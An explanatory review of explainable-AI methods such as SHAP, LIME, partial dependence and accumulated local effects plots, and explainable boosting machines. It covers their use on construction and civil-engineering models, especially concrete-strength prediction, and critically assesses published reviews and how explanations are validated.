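# Explainable AI in construction and civil engineering: applications and evidence

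## How the explanation methods work and what it means to validate them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) covers methods that show why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or how it behaves overall. In construction and civil engineering, researchers apply these methods mostly to models that use a row of measurements to predict a single number, such as the strength of a concrete mix, the yearly energy use of a house, the movement of an excavation wall, or the speed of a tunnel boring machine. Many of these models predict well, but few are simple enough for a person to trace how they reach a prediction, and an engineer who must justify a design needs to know what the prediction is based on. The explanation methods come from computer science and statistics, and they differ in what they compute. Checking whether their explanations are correct requires separate tests.

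### From a mix recipe to a predicted strength

Concrete is the simplest example. Peng and Zhu (2026) used 1,107 laboratory records in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Compressive Strength Prediction of GGBS–Fly Ash Blended Concrete*. Each record lists the amounts of cement, water, sand, stone, ground blast-furnace slag, fly ash and superplasticizer in a mix, along with the sample's age when a laboratory crushed it. Slag and fly ash are industrial by-products that replace part of the cement, and superplasticizer is an additive that keeps wet concrete workable with less water. The predicted output is compressive strength, the pressure at which the sample fails, in megapascals (MPa). Casting and crushing trial mixes takes weeks, so a reasonably accurate estimate from the recipe alone is useful.

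Most models in this field are based on the decision tree, which sorts each mix through a series of yes-or-no questions (is it older than 14 days?) and predicts its strength as the average of the known mixes in the same group. A tree ensemble combines many such trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data and averages their predictions, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

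A small decision tree fits on a page, but several hundred trees or the weights of a neural network do not. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a review for construction researchers, Love, Fang and colleagues (2022) use "black box" to mean an algorithm that produces useful information without revealing anything about its internal workings.

Researchers fit a model to one part of their records, the training data, and judge it on the rest, the test data. Peng and Zhu held back 225 records from 106 recipes and developed their models on the other 882. They kept all records of the same recipe, whatever the age at testing, on the same side of the split. Otherwise a model could predict a recipe's 28-day strength well only because the recipe's 7-day strength was in the training data.

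Two measures recur in nearly every study. The coefficient of determination, R², compares the model's squared errors with those of a forecaster who always answers with the average:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{total squared error of the model}}{\text{total squared error of the average}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement on the average. The root mean squared error, RMSE, is the typical size of an error in the unit of the output, with large errors counting more heavily:

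$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is a measured strength, $\hat y_i$ the prediction for it and $n$ the number of test samples. Peng and Zhu's XGBoost model had an RMSE of 5.095 MPa on the held-back recipes. In *Innovative sustainable concrete with waste glass materials*, the best model reached a test R² of 0.964 and an RMSE of 2.05 MPa. The lower RMSE doesn't make it the better model, because RMSE depends on how widely the strengths vary. The waste-glass model's R² and RMSE together imply that the test strengths had a standard deviation of only about 11 MPa.

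Neither measure shows how a model arrives at its output, and engineers have reasons to want to know. Love and colleagues attribute construction firms' hesitancy towards AI to its unexplained decisions, not to an aversion to the technology. *Modeling strength characteristics of basalt fiber reinforced concrete* (Kulasooriya, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2023) lists what structural engineers want from interpretation: to identify how inputs interact and the underlying reasoning, to establish trust among users and specialists, and to explain a method to people without technical training. According to Deger, Kaya and Wallace (2023), in *Estimate Deformation Capacity of Non-Ductile RC Shear Walls using Explainable Boosting Machine*, black-box models are not fully accepted in earthquake engineering despite their accuracy, because they may not agree with true physical behaviour.

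### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its inputs

Researchers who study concrete use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) more than any other explanation method. SHAP is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each input a number for its share in one prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on a game theory rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among the players. SHAP treats the inputs as players and divides among them the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

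1. Compute the average prediction over the data. This is the base value, the best guess for a mix about which nothing is known.
2. For every possible subset of the inputs, compute the expected prediction given only the values of those inputs.
3. Pick one input. For each subset that lacks it, record how far the expected prediction moves when that input joins.
4. Average these movements, with weights that make every order of adding the inputs count equally.

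In symbols, with $d$ inputs forming the set $N$, and $v(S)$ the expected prediction given only the inputs in subset $S$, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the movement from step 3. The fraction in front is the probability that the inputs before $i$ in a random ordering of all the inputs are exactly those in $S$.

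In an invented example, a model predicts concrete strength from two inputs, the water-cement ratio (the mass of water divided by the mass of cement) and the age of the concrete. The average predicted strength is 35 MPa. For one particular mix, the expected prediction is 45 MPa if only the water-cement ratio is known, 39 MPa if only the age is known, and 55 MPa if both are known. The prediction from both inputs is 20 MPa above the average, and the method divides this difference between them.

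| Order of adding the inputs | Movement due to the ratio | Movement due to the age |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, then age | 45 − 35 = 10 | 55 − 45 = 10 |
| Age, then ratio | 55 − 39 = 16 | 39 − 35 = 4 |
| Average (SHAP share) | 13 | 7 |

The formula gives the same result. With $d=2$ both weights equal one half, so

$$\phi_{\text{ratio}}=\tfrac12(45-35)+\tfrac12(55-39)=13,\qquad \phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac12(39-35)+\tfrac12(55-45)=7$$

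The shares, 13 and 7 MPa, add up to the 20 MPa gap. On their own, the two inputs account for 10 and 4 MPa, and the remaining 6 MPa arise only from their combination. SHAP splits this joint effect equally, adding 3 MPa to each share, so a reader who sees only the shares cannot tell that the joint effect exists.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of this additive kind has three properties: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input whose effect within the model grows or stays the same never receives a smaller share. The proof does not specify how to treat an "absent" input, which matters because most models cannot run with a missing value. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the main options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A conditional calculation averages over mixes that resemble this one in the known inputs. An interventional calculation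 fills in the missing values from other mixes, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. The results agree in general only when the inputs vary independently, and Sarpong and Commey consider a Shapley value underdetermined if it is reported without this choice. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional calculation, then offered independence as an assumption that simplifies the computation.

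The credit an input receives depends just as much on the reference used for comparison. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, each equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit if both are 0 in the reference, but the second gets all of it if only the second is 0. Both results are correct for their respective references. A share of 13 MPa is therefore always relative to some background set of mixes, and a background of high-strength concretes would give a different figure.

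Calculating exact SHAP values takes a lot of computation. Ten inputs already make 1,024 subsets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the computation by sampling subsets and fitting a weighted regression. For tree ensembles, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presented the first algorithm whose running time does not double with every added input. That speed is probably part of the reason concrete researchers so often pair tree ensembles with SHAP.

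### LIME: a straight line around one case

LIME, or local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, relies on the idea that a simple formula may describe a model well enough near a single case, even if the model as a whole is complex. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) developed it for text and images in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and the same procedure works on tables of numbers.

For the mix with the predicted 55 MPa, the program generates several thousand variants by altering the water, the age and the other inputs. It runs every variant through the original model and records the predicted strengths. It then weights each variant by its closeness to the original mix and fits a linear regression in which near variants count heavily and distant ones hardly at all. The coefficients of that regression are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

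$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f$ is the black box, $z$ runs over the variants, $D$ measures the distance from the original case $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated formulas, for instance by capping the number of inputs that may appear.

The user has to choose the width $\sigma$, which determines what counts as near. With a wide setting, the line averages over regions where the model behaves differently, while a narrow one leaves only a handful of variants with any weight. The variants are also drawn at random, so a second run can return different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines these sources of uncertainty and warns users not to overlook them. If the model curves sharply even close to the case, no straight line will describe it. An advantage of LIME is that users can measure how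 well the line matches the black box on the variants, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting that fit with the explanation.

A LIME coefficient is a slope, such as the MPa of predicted strength gained per extra day of age near a given mix. A SHAP share is an input's contribution to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) use medical data in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* to show that both can change when the analyst picks another model or when inputs vary together.

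### Curves for the model as a whole

SHAP and LIME give local explanations, which concern one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's general pattern. Analysts can build one from local explanations, usually by averaging the absolute SHAP values of each input over all the mixes. They use absolute values because if the water-cement ratio adds 13 MPa to one mix's prediction and subtracts 13 MPa from another's, the plain average is zero even though the input changes both predictions. Ranking inputs by their average absolute values shows how much each one changes the predictions, but not in which direction.

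Partial dependence plots (PDPs) keep the direction. To draw one for the water-cement ratio, an analyst sets the ratio to 0.40 in every row of the data, leaves all other inputs as they were, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the predictions. That gives one point of the curve. Repeating the procedure at 0.45, 0.50 and so on gives the rest:

$$\hat f_{\text{PD}}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x,\mathbf{x}_{i,\text{other}})$$

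The trouble lies in the altered rows. Forcing a high water content onto a mix that contains a heavy dose of superplasticizer creates a recipe that no one would cast and on which the model had no training data. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots as a remedy. The analyst cuts the range of the input into short intervals. Within the interval from 0.40 to 0.45, only the mixes whose ratio really lies there take part. The model predicts each of them twice, once with the ratio at 0.40 and once at 0.45, and the analyst averages the differences. Adding up these average steps from left to right yields the curve:

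$$\hat f_{\text{ALE}}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in \text{interval }k}\bigl[f(z_k,\mathbf{x}_{i,\text{other}})-f(z_{k-1},\mathbf{x}_{i,\text{other}})\bigr]-c$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the ends of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of mixes in it, and the constant $c$ centres the curve on zero. If the average prediction falls by 4 MPa across one interval and by 3 MPa across the next, the curve drops by 7 MPa over the two. ALE compares each mix with itself, so the contributions of its other inputs cancel out of the difference. It also needs fewer model runs. A PDP with 50 grid points needs 25 times as many.

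Apley tested both curves on artificial data with a known answer. The 200 points had two inputs that rose and fell almost in step, and the output was the first input plus the square of the second. Apley fitted a tree with 100 leaves to the data. The ALE curves came close to the true straight line and the true parabola, while the PDPs were far off. Apley got the same pattern with neural networks on 50 noisy data sets. The PDPs averaged the model's output correctly, but the averages included combinations of inputs that did not occur in the data.

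PDP and ALE curves can both mislead when inputs interact strongly. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, both curves are flat for either input, even though changing that input alters nearly every individual prediction. Apley advises plotting pairs of inputs together in such cases.

### Models that need no separate explanation

An alternative is to use a model that a person can read directly. In a linear regression, each input has one coefficient that applies to every prediction, such as the change in predicted strength, in MPa, for each extra kilogram of cement when the other inputs stay the same. In a small decision tree, an engineer can follow a mix from the first split to the final value. Love and colleagues point out that even linear models and trees stop being interpretable once they grow large enough, and that the point where this happens is subjective.

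The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an attempt to keep the readability without giving up the accuracy. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe it as a sum of separate curves, one for each input, with a few terms for pairs of inputs if they help:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The function $g$ adapts the formula to the kind of output, and for a quantity such as strength it can leave the value unchanged. The training program builds each curve out of small trees. It works on one input at a time, in rotation and in very small steps, so that the order of the inputs does not matter. To make a prediction, the program looks up the value of each curve and adds the values. These values are the local explanation, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) rightly calls such explanations exact, since they do not approximate another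 model.

Deger and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy. They used twelve inputs from 286 laboratory specimens to predict how far concrete shear walls, which resist sideways earthquake loads, can deform before they fail. Over ten random splits, the EBM and a random forest both had a mean test R² of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for XGBoost, 0.67 for a single decision tree and 0.41 for a regularised linear regression. Each test set held only about 29 walls, so the gap between the EBM and XGBoost means little, but the much larger gap between the EBM and the linear model is more meaningful. The EBM performed about as well with just four inputs (wall thickness, shear span ratio, axial load ratio and shear demand), and this smaller model is even easier to interpret.

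### Three questions to ask of an explanation

The curves an EBM displays are the model itself, so their fit to the model needs no checking. Validation still has to establish whether they describe the wall's behaviour and whether seeing them helps an engineer design better. SHAP, LIME and the other methods need both of these checks, plus a check that their explanations match the model.

**Faithfulness** means that an explanation correctly describes what the model does. It depends only on the explanation and the model, so researchers can test it on a computer without new concrete samples. One test is to alter the inputs and compare the change in the prediction with the change that the explanation implies. Another is to retrain the model on shuffled strength values. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot be describing what the model had learned. The most direct test is to plant a known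 pattern in the training data, confirm that the model depends on it, and check whether the explanation method finds it.

These tests have weaknesses, as Sarpong and Commey document. Altering inputs can produce unrealistic recipes, and a large drop in the prediction then reflects the model's poor behaviour on those recipes rather than the importance of the input. Retraining the model after removing inputs controls for this but takes much more computation. Rankings of methods also differ from one faithfulness measure to the next. SHAP shares always add up to the prediction because the formula guarantees it, so this is not evidence of faithfulness.

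**Physical correctness** means that the explanation is right about the concrete, the building or the ground, so it has to be tested against something outside the model. For concrete, researchers can run a controlled experiment in which they cast pairs of mixes that differ in one ingredient, cure them alike, crush them at the same age and compare the difference in strength with the one the explanation implies. They can't dig the same tunnel twice, so for ground and buildings they may have to use data simulated from known equations or an explicit causal model instead.

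Many studies validate an explanation only by checking that it agrees with engineering knowledge. Deger and colleagues, for example, found that wall thickness and shear span ratio ranked highest in their EBM, and noted that thin walls are more prone to buckling as the concrete spalls, while slender walls deform further before they fail. Such agreement is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass. A ranking can agree with engineering knowledge even when the size of every effect is wrong, and a specialist who has already seen the ranking can usually think of a mechanism that fits it.

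In published applied papers, Sarpong and Commey found interpretations that no standard attribution method supports without strong further assumptions. One is that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's share. Another is that the input with the larger share matters more for the underlying phenomenon. In the worked example above, the 13 MPa is the ratio's share of the gap between one mix and the average, not a forecast of what an engineer would gain by reducing the water.

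**Usefulness** is whether the explanation improves a person's understanding or decisions. Testing it requires people, a task with a known right answer, and a comparison between those who had the explanation and those who did not. Ribeiro and colleagues ran similar experiments, in which non-experts used LIME to pick which of two text classifiers would work better on new material. Tests with specialists doing their real work are the most relevant to a construction firm, but Sarpong and Commey report that such tests are rare in research on attribution methods generally. Love and colleagues write that end-users seldom validate the outputs of construction models in practice. Questionnaires are more common, but they measure other things, such as perceived fidelity, which *Leveraging explainable AI for informed building retrofit decisions* (Leuthe, Mirlach and colleagues, 2024) defines as how correct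 an explanation seems to the user.

An explanation can be faithful to a model but false about the material, and whether it is useful can depend on the reader. In an invented example, a laboratory crushes most of its fly-ash mixes at 90 days and its ordinary mixes at 28, but does not record the ages in the data file. Concrete gains strength with time, so a model fitted to the file predicts higher strengths for mixes with fly ash, and SHAP attributes +6 MPa to the ash. The explanation is faithful to the model because setting the ash to zero in the input row lowers the prediction. It is false about concrete, however, because when an engineer casts matched pairs and crushes them all at 28 days, the fly-ash mixes are weaker. An engineer who takes the explanation as advice orders a mix that misses its 28-day strength, while one who knows fly ash suspects the data and rejects the model.

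Ribeiro and colleagues describe a real case like the second engineer's. Their classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation was useful because it showed that the classifier depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

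An explanation can also be physically plausible but misdescribe the model. Suppose a model's output depends only on cement content, but a poor LIME fit credits the water-cement ratio instead. This is an easy mistake when the two are strongly correlated, as they are in Peng and Zhu's data (−0.88). The explanation would agree with any concrete textbook, and a panel of engineers would probably approve it, even though it is wrong about the model. An explanation that is both faithful and physically correct can still be unhelpful. For example, a designer who has to reach a set strength at 28 days gains nothing from learning that older concrete is stronger.

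## What published reviews say the literature covers

Several groups have reviewed how construction researchers use explanation methods and whether they check the results. Love and colleagues released a narrative review in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2023. They chose a narrative review because XAI was too new in construction for a systematic one, and they named only five studies that had used it, two of them just published. Of seven earlier reviews of AI in construction, six did not address XAI and one mentioned it in passing.

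The figure of five, like any such total, depends on what is considered XAI, and Love and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this. They also describe research on tenders in the Swiss construction sector, in which a regression with only a few inputs predicted whether bidders had colluded. These studies are not among the five, although a person can read such a model directly.

*Integrating Evidence into the Design of XAI and AI-based Decision Support Systems* (2024) reports that numerous construction studies use LIME and mentions several that use counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the prediction. One of the counterfactual studies concerns ground settlement during tunnel construction.

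### Fifty-five articles on construction management

Naghdi, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in construction engineering and management*, carried out the systematic search that Love and colleagues had thought premature. They followed PRISMA, a reporting standard under which reviewers state where they searched, how many records they removed at each stage and why. They searched two general research indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, and two engineering collections, IEEE Xplore and the American Society of Civil Engineers library. They kept 55 journal articles and sorted them by theme, application area, type of model, explanation approach and limitations.

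Researchers are publishing more studies of explainable AI in construction and civil engineering, and they commonly use SHAP to interpret tree-based and ensemble models. Much of the evidence about construction therefore comes from this combination and is subject to the weaknesses of both SHAP and the models.

Naghdi and colleagues list small and imbalanced datasets among the main problems. These affect explanations as well as predictions. In an invented example, a contractor has records of 1,000 working days, 10 of them with an accident. A model that always predicts "no accident" is right 99% of the time, and all its SHAP values are zero because no input changes the output. A more flexible model might learn whatever the ten accident days have in common. If seven of them were Mondays, SHAP may correctly show that the model relies on whether the day is a Monday, but a different ten accidents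 could produce a different ranking of the inputs.

Validation across contexts is also weak. A model fitted to one firm's projects may fail on another's, in which case its explanations describe, at best, a pattern in the first firm's projects. Naghdi and colleagues found limited human evaluation, so the usefulness of the explanations is mostly untested. Few researchers have connected their explanations to the software that construction firms already use, such as building information models (shared digital descriptions of a building's parts) and digital twins (virtual copies that sensors keep up to date).

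### The case for a readable model

In *Bridging AI and explainability in civil engineering*, Hasan and Lu (2025) review the literature on decision-support algorithms in civil engineering, specifically in construction engineering and management, and assess one method, the enhanced model tree. They find that it has strong potential compared with the algorithms in common use.

An ordinary decision tree predicts the same strength for every concrete mix in a group. A model tree instead fits a separate linear regression within each group $\ell$:

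$$\hat y=\beta_{0,\ell}+\sum_j \beta_{j,\ell}\,x_j$$

Suppose a tree separates mixes younger than 14 days from older ones, and the coefficient of the water-cement ratio is −50 MPa in the young group and −80 MPa in the old. An engineer can see that raising the ratio by 0.1 lowers the prediction by 5 MPa for a young mix and by 8 MPa for an older one. A plain linear regression would use one coefficient for both. Scientia's *Explainable AI for Industrial Processes in Construction*, a plain-language account of Lu's research, also uses concrete as its example, and reports that neural networks predict the quality of mixes effectively but that many researchers find them too complicated to understand and put into practice.

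Hasan and Lu's "enhanced" version, published in 2023 to predict construction productivity, also estimates how much the output varies with the random sample of data. This addition is sensible because datasets in the field are small, and a single prediction can look more certain than it is.

Hasan and Lu conclude that their invention shows strong potential, but that verdict would carry more weight from an independent team. A coefficient can also be easy to read and still misrepresent how concrete behaves. Cement content and the water-cement ratio are strongly correlated in many datasets, so a regression can give cement a negative coefficient and still predict well.

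Hasan and Lu also propose a framework for assessing XAI in civil engineering, based on the problem's context, the data constraints and the model's explainability. These criteria are reasonable for choosing a model, but they do not test its explanations.

### Railways, bridges and tunnels in service

The largest of these reviews is *Shedding Light on Explainable AI*, in which Hu, Atta and colleagues (2026) analysed 163 studies on maintaining transport infrastructure. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for research published between 2015 and March 2025.

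The selection figures in Hu and colleagues' review do not add up. The reviewers began with 450 records and had 390 left after removing duplicates and obviously irrelevant papers. They read 301 in full and excluded 174, which should leave 127, but the review's total is 163. That total results from subtracting only the 138 papers that did not deal with infrastructure, and not the 36 that were unrelated to managing or maintaining it. Either the reviewers counted those 36 twice among the exclusions, or the final set includes papers that their criteria rule out.

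Maintenance engineers often work with photographs and continuous sensor readings, so the explanation methods differ from those in concrete research. One prominent method is Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image that most influenced a neural network's classification. Hu and colleagues tried Grad-CAM and three related methods on photographs of rail fasteners from a university test track. They describe what each method can highlight, such as wear or defects, but report no measurement of how well the highlighted regions match the real damage. They also set out to learn which techniques researchers use most, but give no counts for individual techniques.

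The reviews are more informative about how researchers evaluate explanations. Some researchers alter the inputs, or hide part of an image, and observe how the output changes. Others add slight noise or retrain the model from a different random start to see whether the explanation stays the same. Stability is desirable, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Stricter checks, including tests on data unlike the training data, remain limited.

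When researchers evaluate how explanations affect decisions, they mostly ask engineers whether an explanation agrees with known failure mechanisms, and rarely measure decision time or errors. Hu and colleagues treat the engineers' agreement as a proxy for usefulness. This is generous, because an engineer who recognises a familiar failure mechanism in a heat map has judged only that the explanation is plausible, and may make the same decision as without it. Hu and colleagues also write that explanations have significantly improved the speed of decisions, but they cite no study for this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with their finding that researchers rarely measure it.

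Hu and colleagues' citations are another reason for caution. They cite an article on the COVID-19 pandemic and Nigerian education for their division of evaluation into predictive performance, explanation quality and effects on decisions. One of their two references for engineers' reviews of explanations is a survey of wireless networks. Their general finding agrees with that of Naghdi and colleagues and is probably right, but a reader cannot trace it to particular infrastructure studies.

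### Which subjects the reviews include

Other reviews cover neighbouring fields. Tosan, Nourani and colleagues (2026), in *The Transparency Revolution in Geohazard Science*, started with 482 articles on natural hazards and kept 87, most of them about landslides and floods. They call SHAP the de facto standard for post-hoc explanation and found that tree ensembles were the main models, much as in construction management. *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Urban Building Energy Modeling* (2025) covers city-scale models of building energy use, including their use in planning retrofits, and calls for ways to evaluate explanations in real use. Haghighat, MohammadiSavadkoohi and Shafiabady, in *Applications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) and interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, focus on energy efficiency and management in smart buildings. Mora and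 Tang (2026), in *Explainable AI for CO2 emissions reduction in housing manufacturing*, deal with emissions from making houses.

The table compares the scopes of the main reviews with four subjects: concrete strength, building retrofit, excavation and tunnelling.

| Review | Literature | Coverage of the four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Naghdi and colleagues | 55 articles on construction engineering and management | Only studies that count as construction management; wider civil engineering serves as background |
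| Hasan and Lu | Decision support in civil engineering | Concrete and retrofit appear among the references; no title mentions excavation or tunnelling |
| Hu and colleagues | 163 studies of transport infrastructure | Maintenance of finished tunnels, but not their excavation; none of the other three |
| Tosan and colleagues | 87 studies of geohazards | None directly, though some studies concern subsidence and failures of geotechnical structures |
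| *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Urban Building Energy Modeling* | Energy models of urban buildings | Retrofit only |

None of these reviews covers all four subjects. They cover retrofit best. Laboratory work on concrete mixes belongs to materials research, so the 55 articles that Naghdi and colleagues reviewed probably exclude most of it. Excavation and tunnel boring do not fit well within any of the reviews. A study of a boring machine's speed is not about maintenance, and it is unlikely to contain the words Tosan and colleagues searched for, such as "landslide", "flood" and "earthquake".

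The sum of 55, 163 and 87 also doesn't measure the size of the field, because the same article could appear in more than one review and the reviews had different inclusion rules. For instance, Hu and colleagues accepted conference papers, while Tosan and colleagues excluded them.

### What a count can establish

A careful reviewer can count how often researchers used a method or reported a test, but even this count depends on the search. Hu and colleagues and Tosan and colleagues both list SHAP and LIME by name among their search terms, but not partial dependence or accumulated local effects. Their searches could easily miss a study that used only those last two methods and was not described as explainable or interpretable. SHAP is so common that it would very likely still be the most used method if such studies were included, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

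A review's inclusion rules can also make a field look more thorough than it is. Tosan and colleagues excluded articles that used XAI superficially, such as those with a standard plot of input importance and no deeper analysis. This is a sensible way to find good work to learn from, but the remaining 87 articles are a poor guide to how carefully the average researcher uses explanations.

The finding that few researchers test explanations on people is fairly reliable, because it is clear whether an article describes such a test. A construction company may have run trials that it never published, but these cannot help an engineer elsewhere decide whether to rely on an explanation.

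Reviewers cannot establish whether explanations are right by counting studies. They can record that a study ranked the water-cement ratio first, but they need the model to check whether the ranking is faithful to it, and independent evidence about concrete to check whether the ranking is physically correct. Agreement among many studies can be weaker evidence than it appears. If 40 teams train tree ensembles on the same public dataset of concrete mixes, apply SHAP and report the same ranking, they have largely repeated one analysis, including any error caused by correlated inputs in that dataset. Rankings that contradict textbooks may also be harder to publish.

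Tosan and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that explanations reveal thresholds and interactions that give deeper insight into the mechanisms behind hazards. They also list separating correlation from causation among the unsolved problems. A sharp bend in a SHAP plot at a hillside slope of 30 degrees shows where the model's predictions change. Tree ensembles always change their predictions in steps, so some of these thresholds may come from the type of model rather than the hillside.

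## Explanations drawn from laboratory data on concrete strength

Research on concrete strength relies heavily on one public dataset of 1,030 samples, and the studies follow much the same routine. Researchers take a table of mix quantities and ages, set part of it aside for testing, train five to eighteen models on the rest and compare their errors. They run SHAP on the most accurate model, or on a tree ensemble that is nearly as accurate, and rank the inputs by average absolute SHAP value. They then compare the ranking with what engineers already know about concrete. Kulasooriya and colleagues, who compared several explanation methods on basalt-fibre concrete, noted that earlier studies of concrete strength had mostly used SHAP alone.

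### The public dataset

I-Cheng Yeh compiled the samples and published a neural-network study of them in 1998. Anyone can now download the file from the University of California, Irvine's machine-learning repository. Zhen, Qu and colleagues (2025) report in *High-Performance Concrete Strength Regression Based on Machine Learning with Feature Contribution Visualization* that Yeh's study used only about 700 of the samples. They used the full file because discarding samples might have introduced a selection bias.

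Each row gives seven quantities in kilograms per cubic metre of concrete, the age at testing and the measured strength.

| Column | Minimum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 102 | 540 | 281 |
| Blast-furnace slag | 0 | 359 | 74 |
| Fly ash | 0 | 200 | 54 |
| Water | 122 | 247 | 182 |
| Superplasticizer | 0 | 32 | 6 |
| Coarse aggregate (stone) | 801 | 1,145 | 973 |
| Fine aggregate (sand) | 594 | 993 | 774 |
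| Age (days) | 1 | 365 | 46 |
| Strength (MPa) | 2.3 | 82.6 | 35.8 |

At least half the samples contain no fly ash, and three quarters were no more than 56 days old when crushed. The file has no columns for cement grade, stone type, curing temperature or laboratory.

*Unboxing machine learning models for concrete strength prediction using XAI* (Elhishi, Elashry and El-Metwally, 2023) includes a few rows of the dataset, two of which describe nearly identical mixes. Both have 540 kg of cement, 162 kg of water, 2.5 kg of superplasticizer, 676 kg of sand, no slag and no fly ash, and both were 28 days old. The mix with 1,040 kg of stone reached 79.99 MPa, while the one with 1,055 kg reached 61.89 MPa. An extra 15 kg of stone can hardly explain a gap of 18 MPa, so the cause is probably something the dataset does not record, or an error.

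The weaker twin appears to be the worked example in *Advanced Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Concrete Compressive Strength* (Nikoopayan Tak, Feng and Mahgoub, 2025). The model predicted a strength of 62.67 MPa for this mix. SHAP started from the average prediction of 32.49 MPa and added 30.82 MPa for the low water-cement ratio of 0.3 and 4.37 MPa for the age, with smaller contributions from the other inputs. The stronger twin has the same ratio and age, so this seemingly complete explanation cannot account for the 18 MPa difference between the two mixes unless it attributes that difference to a small change in the amount of stone.

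The inputs also overlap, because the ingredients have to fill one cubic metre and a mix with more water has less room for stone and sand. Nikoopayan Tak and colleagues measured this overlap with the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ measures how well the other inputs predict the one in question. They obtained 95 for water and 85 for coarse aggregate, while a common threshold for concern is 5. The true overlap is probably smaller, because their function exaggerates it for inputs that vary little around a large average, unless the user adds a constant term. When they replaced cement, water and the two aggregates with two ratios, water to cement and coarse to fine aggregate, the factor for the water-cement ratio was still 10.

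### Six studies and their rankings

The studies follow a similar routine but differ in how they choose a model and prepare the data. In *A novel approach to explain the black-box nature of machine learning*, Ekanayake, Meddage and Rathnayake (2022) explained XGBoost because it was easier to interpret, although another of their six models had a lower RMSE (3.15 against 3.60 MPa). Zhen and colleagues also chose XGBoost, over a combination of models that was better by only 0.04 MPa. Nikoopayan Tak and colleagues deleted duplicates and outliers, many of them unusually old samples, which left 911 rows. They acknowledge that some of the deleted samples may have been valid.

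In *Improving Concrete Strength Prediction with Domain-Informed Feature Engineering and Machine Learning*, Hossain (2026) kept the outliers and added inputs based on engineering knowledge, including the water-cement ratio, the total binder (cement, slag and fly ash), the logarithm and square of age, and products such as slag times age. For *Prediction of Compressive Strength of Concrete Using Explainable Machine Learning Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) produced their own data at the central laboratory of a Beijing subway project, casting three cubes from each of 223 mixes and crushing them all at 28 days. Their best model was CatBoost, another tree ensemble that adds trees one at a time.

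| Study | Samples and split (training/test) | Model | R² and RMSE | Highest SHAP ranks, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekanayake and colleagues | 1,030; random 60/40 | XGBoost | 0.95; 3.60 MPa, apparently including training data | Age, cement |
| Elhishi and colleagues | 1,030; 80/20 | XGBoost | 0.91; 4.37 MPa | Cement, age, water |
| Nikoopayan Tak and colleagues | 911; 80/20, balanced by strength | Gradient boosting | 0.94; 3.97 MPa | Water-cement ratio, age |
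| Zhen and colleagues | 1,005; random 70/30 | XGBoost | 0.92; 4.82 MPa | Age, cement, water |
| Hossain | Public file; random 80/20 | Gradient boosting | 0.90; 4.98 MPa | Binder, water-cement ratio, logarithm of age |
| Fu and colleagues | 223 of their own; 80/20 | CatBoost | 0.94; 2.71 MPa | Cement, water, superplasticizer |

Hossain's added inputs helped the simple models most. The R² of linear regression rose from 0.628 to 0.835 and its RMSE fell from 9.80 to 6.52 MPa, while the R² of gradient boosting rose only from 0.881 to 0.904. Linear regression fits a straight line to age, but adding the logarithm of age as an input lets it fit a curve. A decision tree gains nothing from that input, because splitting the samples at the logarithm of 14 days produces the same two groups as splitting them at 14 days.

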